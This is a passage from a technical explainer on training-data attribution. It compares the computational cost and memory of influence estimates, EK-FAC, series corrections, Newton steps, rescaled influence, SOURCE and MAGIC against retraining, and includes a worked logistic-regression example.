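An exact derivative is useful only if the result of training changes smoothly with the data weights. If tiny changes in those weights lead to very different model parameters, the derivative can be correct at ε = 0 and still be useless for predicting the effect of removing data entirely. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth in this sense.

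Adam is one source of trouble because it divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. When that average is close to zero, a small change in the data can alter the update a great deal. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the square root. Gunn does the same and replaces the kinked ReLU activation with a smooth one. Another remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and differentiate only the rest of the run, but this leaves out the influence of the earliest data. People who want to explain an existing model can't make such changes to its training.

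The fixed seed also limits what MAGIC predicts. In these tests, a removed example gets a weight of zero and every other example keeps its place in the batch order. Deleting data and retraining in the usual way would reshuffle the batches, adding seed noise that MAGIC doesn't predict.

The language-model results for MAGIC all come from fine-tuning, where training is short and starts from fixed pretrained weights. This probably makes the run closer to linear in the data weights than pretraining would be. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC and SOURCE out of their pretraining experiments because neither scales well to many test items.

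## What each correction costs

A correction is worth using only if it takes less work than retraining without the removed examples. Suppose there are n training examples, d weights, q test queries and g groups to remove, each with m examples. Most of the work consists of four operations:

- A gradient takes one forward and backward pass on one example.
- A Hessian-vector product takes as long as a few gradients for each example it covers.
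- A solve multiplies one vector by the inverse Hessian. An iterative solver needs hundreds or thousands of Hessian-vector products for this, usually on small batches. With a factorized Hessian in memory, a solve takes about d² multiplications, and with EK-FAC about d^1.5.
- A training run takes n gradients per epoch.

The table gives the computation needed to predict every group's effect on every query. A method is additive if a group's score is the sum of its members' scores.

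| Method | Main work | Numbers stored | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate, iterative solver | q solves, n gradients | qd | Yes |
| Influence estimate, EK-FAC | 3n gradients, one fit of about d^1.5 operations, q cheap solves | 3d + qd | Yes |
| Series correction | q + g solves, n gradients, g Hessian-vector products on m examples | (q + g)d | No |
| Series with third derivatives | As above, plus g third-derivative products on n examples | (q + g)d | No |
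| Newton step | g solves, each with a different Hessian | gd | No |
| Rescaled influence, generalized linear model | As for the influence estimate, plus n leverages | d² | Yes |
| Interaction term, known groups | g solves, n gradients, gq Hessian-vector products on test examples | gd | No |
| Interaction term, choosing K of P candidates | P solves, P Hessian-vector products, KPr multiplications | 2Pr | No |
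| SOURCE with C checkpoints | C times the EK-FAC estimate | Cd for the checkpoints | Yes |
| MAGIC | q backward passes, each as long as 3 to 5 training runs | About log T training states, for T steps | Yes |
| Retraining | g training runs, times the number of seeds | d | No |

### The first-order estimate

One solve per query is enough for any number of groups. If there are fewer groups than queries, solving once for each group's summed gradient takes less computation. Each training gradient can be used for every query known when it is computed, but later queries require either another pass over the data or stored gradients, which take up nd numbers. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that this pass can be a large part of the computation needed to search for influential examples.

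EK-FAC needs two passes to fit and one more to compute the training gradients. For a square layer with a million weights, the EK-FAC eigendecomposition takes on the order of 10⁹ operations, and the method stores about 3 million numbers. Decomposing the layer's full curvature matrix would take about 10¹⁸ operations and require storing a trillion numbers. Splitting the Hessian into layer blocks without further approximation saves much less. According to Hong and colleagues, the computation then scales with the sum of the cubes of the block sizes, so for a model with d parameters, eight equal layers reduce it from d³ to d³/64. ASTRA adds hundreds of iterations per query to EK-FAC, but all queries share one set of EK-FAC factors.

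### The hidden solve in the series correction

Basu and colleagues describe their correction as needing only one more Hessian-vector product than the first-order estimate. That leaves out a solve. Their second-order term for the test loss is proportional to

∇fᵀ H⁻¹ H_U H⁻¹ g_U,

where g_U is the group's summed gradient and H_U its average Hessian. The inverse Hessian appears twice, with H_U in between. A first-order estimate needs either H⁻¹∇f or H⁻¹g_U, while the correction needs both. For one query and 1,000 groups, the number of solves rises from 1 to 1,001. The authors' count is right only if both vectors are already available. With EK-FAC or a factorized Hessian, the extra solves are cheap, but with an iterative solver they dominate the cost.

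The third-derivative term that Basu and colleagues drop doesn't require another linear solve. Automatic differentiation can compute the product without storing the d³ third derivatives. But the product involves all n training examples, whereas H_U involves only the m in the group.

The interaction term also requires the group's weight shift, which takes a separate solve for each group. For data selection, Heo and colleagues avoid repeating this work by computing each candidate's shift and its product with the test-loss Hessian once, as vectors of length r. They also keep a running sum of these products for the examples already chosen, so scoring a candidate against the whole selection takes one inner product, however large the selection is.

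### Newton steps and rescaling

The influence estimate reuses one inverse Hessian, but a Newton step needs a new one for each group. Rubinstein and Hopkins give this as the reason people rarely use Newton steps at scale. Solving on the query side doesn't help, because the Hessian depends on the group.

Rescaling needs one leverage per training example. In a generalized linear model, computing each leverage takes one product with the inverse Hessian, so the total work is similar to that of building the Hessian. Rubinstein and Hopkins report negligible overhead in all their experiments, which used logistic regression. If only an iterative solver is available, exact leverages need n solves, one for each training example, and the overhead is no longer small.

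### Storing or repeating the training run

SOURCE fits EK-FAC and computes training gradients at every checkpoint. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* used six checkpoints, so SOURCE took six times as much compute as an EK-FAC influence estimate. A variant that averages the weights within each segment multiplies the compute by the number of segments instead, which was usually three.

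Exact unrolling with ordinary backpropagation requires storing the weights from every training step. For a model with 120 million weights trained for 10,000 steps, that would take 4.8 terabytes at four bytes per weight. According to the SOURCE paper, the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling as of 2024 had about 300,000 weights. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) raised this to 2 billion with REPLAY, the algorithm behind MAGIC.

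REPLAY saves memory by repeating parts of training. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to guide data collection for imitation learning, explains that REPLAY reconstructs an intermediate model by rerunning the updates since the last saved checkpoint. A simple version for a run of 10,000 steps could save every hundredth state and rerun each 100-step stretch when the backward pass reaches it. This needs about 200 states in memory at once and one extra training run. For a run of T steps, REPLAY reduces the memory further, to the order of log T states, by taking T + T log T training steps in total.

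Each query takes as much compute as 3 to 5 training runs, so MAGIC takes less compute than retraining only when there are more than 3 to 5 times as many groups as queries. Exact scores for 500 queries would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. Chen and colleagues approximate the scores using fewer backward passes than there are queries. Their algorithm pairs each backward pass with a forward-mode pass, which tracks the effect of a change in the data weights through training, although they describe the method as running on existing machinery "at no extra cost".

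One forward-mode pass can also predict a single group's effect on every query, but this is rarely useful. Each step needs a Hessian-vector product in addition to the ordinary update, so the prediction takes longer than retraining without the group.

### A logistic regression with 1,000 groups

The cat-and-dog classifier from the rescaling experiments has n = 9,600 examples and d = 2,048 weights. Suppose we want the weight change from removing each of g = 1,000 groups of m = 96 examples (1% of the data). Building the Hessian takes nd²/2 multiplications and factorizing it takes d³/6, a total of 21.6 billion. After that, each solve takes about 4 million.

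Retraining can reuse the same factors. Starting from the trained weights, each step multiplies the gradient of the loss on the remaining data by the original inverse Hessian and uses the result to update the weights. The first step is the influence estimate. In the earlier intercept-only regression with 40 positives removed, the total change after each of the first four steps is −0.5, −0.655, −0.687 and −0.692. The true change is −0.693, so the second step is already closer than the Newton step estimate of −0.833.

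With a quadratic loss, each step multiplies the error along each direction by the group's share of the curvature in that direction. If that share is at most 30%, ten steps reduce the error by a factor of more than 100,000. The table's figures are in billions of multiplications, based on ten steps for warm-start retraining and 100 gradient passes for cold-start retraining with an ordinary optimizer.

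| Method | Shared work | Per group | Total, 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | 21.6 | 0.004 | 26 |
| Series correction | 21.6 | 0.009 | 31 |
| Rescaled influence | 41.7 | 0.004 | 46 |
| Series with third derivatives | 21.6 | 0.048 | 70 |
| Newton step, updating the old factors | 21.6 | 0.22 | 237 |
| Warm-start retraining, ten steps | 21.6 | 0.39 | 414 |
| Newton step, new factorization | 21.6 | 1.64 | 1,659 |
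| Cold-start retraining, 100 passes | 0 | 3.9 | 3,893 |

Warm-start retraining takes about a quarter of the computation of Newton steps with a new factorization for each group, and it is more accurate. Extending the Sherman–Morrison formula to groups reduces the computation for a Newton step, but larger groups need more. For groups above about 170 examples, or 1.8% of the data, retraining again takes less computation. Series correction and rescaling still take far less than retraining at this number of groups.

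With only a few groups, the shared work matters most. Cold-start retraining takes fewer multiplications than the influence estimate for up to five groups, and fewer than rescaled influence for up to ten. Measured in running time, these thresholds would shift in favor of methods that factorize the Hessian, because GPUs handle large matrix products especially efficiently.

In a neural network, whether a Newton step takes less compute than retraining depends on the solver. If a solve takes 5,000 iterations on batches of 100 examples, and a Hessian-vector product on one example takes as much compute as three gradients, then one solve takes as much as 1.5 million gradients. That equals training on 50,000 examples for 30 epochs, so a Newton step for each group would save nothing over retraining. A solver that needs 200 iterations would use 25 times less compute, but the result would still be an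 estimate.

### Finding the most influential group

With additive scores, the 96 examples with the largest scores form the group of 96 with the largest estimated effect, so sorting 9,600 numbers is enough to find it. The estimate for any other group is the sum of its stored scores. Rescaled influence, SOURCE and MAGIC keep this advantage.

Without additivity, a group's estimate depends on the combination of examples in it. The 9,600 examples form 46 million pairs, 147 billion triples and more than 10²³⁰ groups of 96. Checking every group of 96 would be impossible even if each estimate took a nanosecond.

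For this search, Basu and colleagues solve a quadratic optimization with one weight per training example and a matrix of products between examples. Written out in full, the matrix has n² entries, which is 92 million here but would be 1.4 trillion for ImageNet's 1.2 million images. They replace the limit on the number of chosen examples with a limit on the sum of the absolute weights, which lets them use projected gradient descent. This makes the search practical, but the solution may not be the best group of exactly the required size.

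The greedy selection by Heo and colleagues takes K rounds and can miss a pair of examples that are useful together if neither looks useful alone. It does not guarantee that the final selection is close to optimal. Sorting finds the best group according to the additive estimate, which may not be the group with the largest true effect.

### Measured running times

Heo and colleagues measured the cost of selecting fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B on eight NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPUs. The figures are GPU-hours summed over all the devices:

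| Selection method | Initial fine-tuning | Selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | None | 23 | 23 |
| Ordinary influence estimates | 9.2 | 22 | 31 |
| With interaction term | 9.2 | 22 | 31 |
| NV-Embed | None | 109 | 109 |
| LESS | 9.2 | 306 | 315 |

Computing gradients for the candidates took nearly all of the 22 hours. The greedy step took about 50 seconds per target task, even though it involves roughly 3.6 billion inner products. The interaction term added so little time because both influence methods used the same stored, compressed gradients. Evaluating a single new group in a model without stored gradients would take much more compute.

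Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC takes 15 minutes on one A100 GPU for a single CIFAR-10 test image. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long, but their running time stays roughly constant as the number of test images grows, so they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 images. The ratio probably reflects the implementations as well as the methods, since fitting EK-FAC once takes only a few passes over the data.

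The logistic regression experiments on rescaled influence took under 100 hours in total on a server with four V100 GPUs. Testing attribution methods on neural networks can take far more compute than running them. For each task in the SOURCE experiments, the researchers retrained on 100 subsets with 5 to 100 seeds per subset, for a total of 500 to 10,000 training runs.
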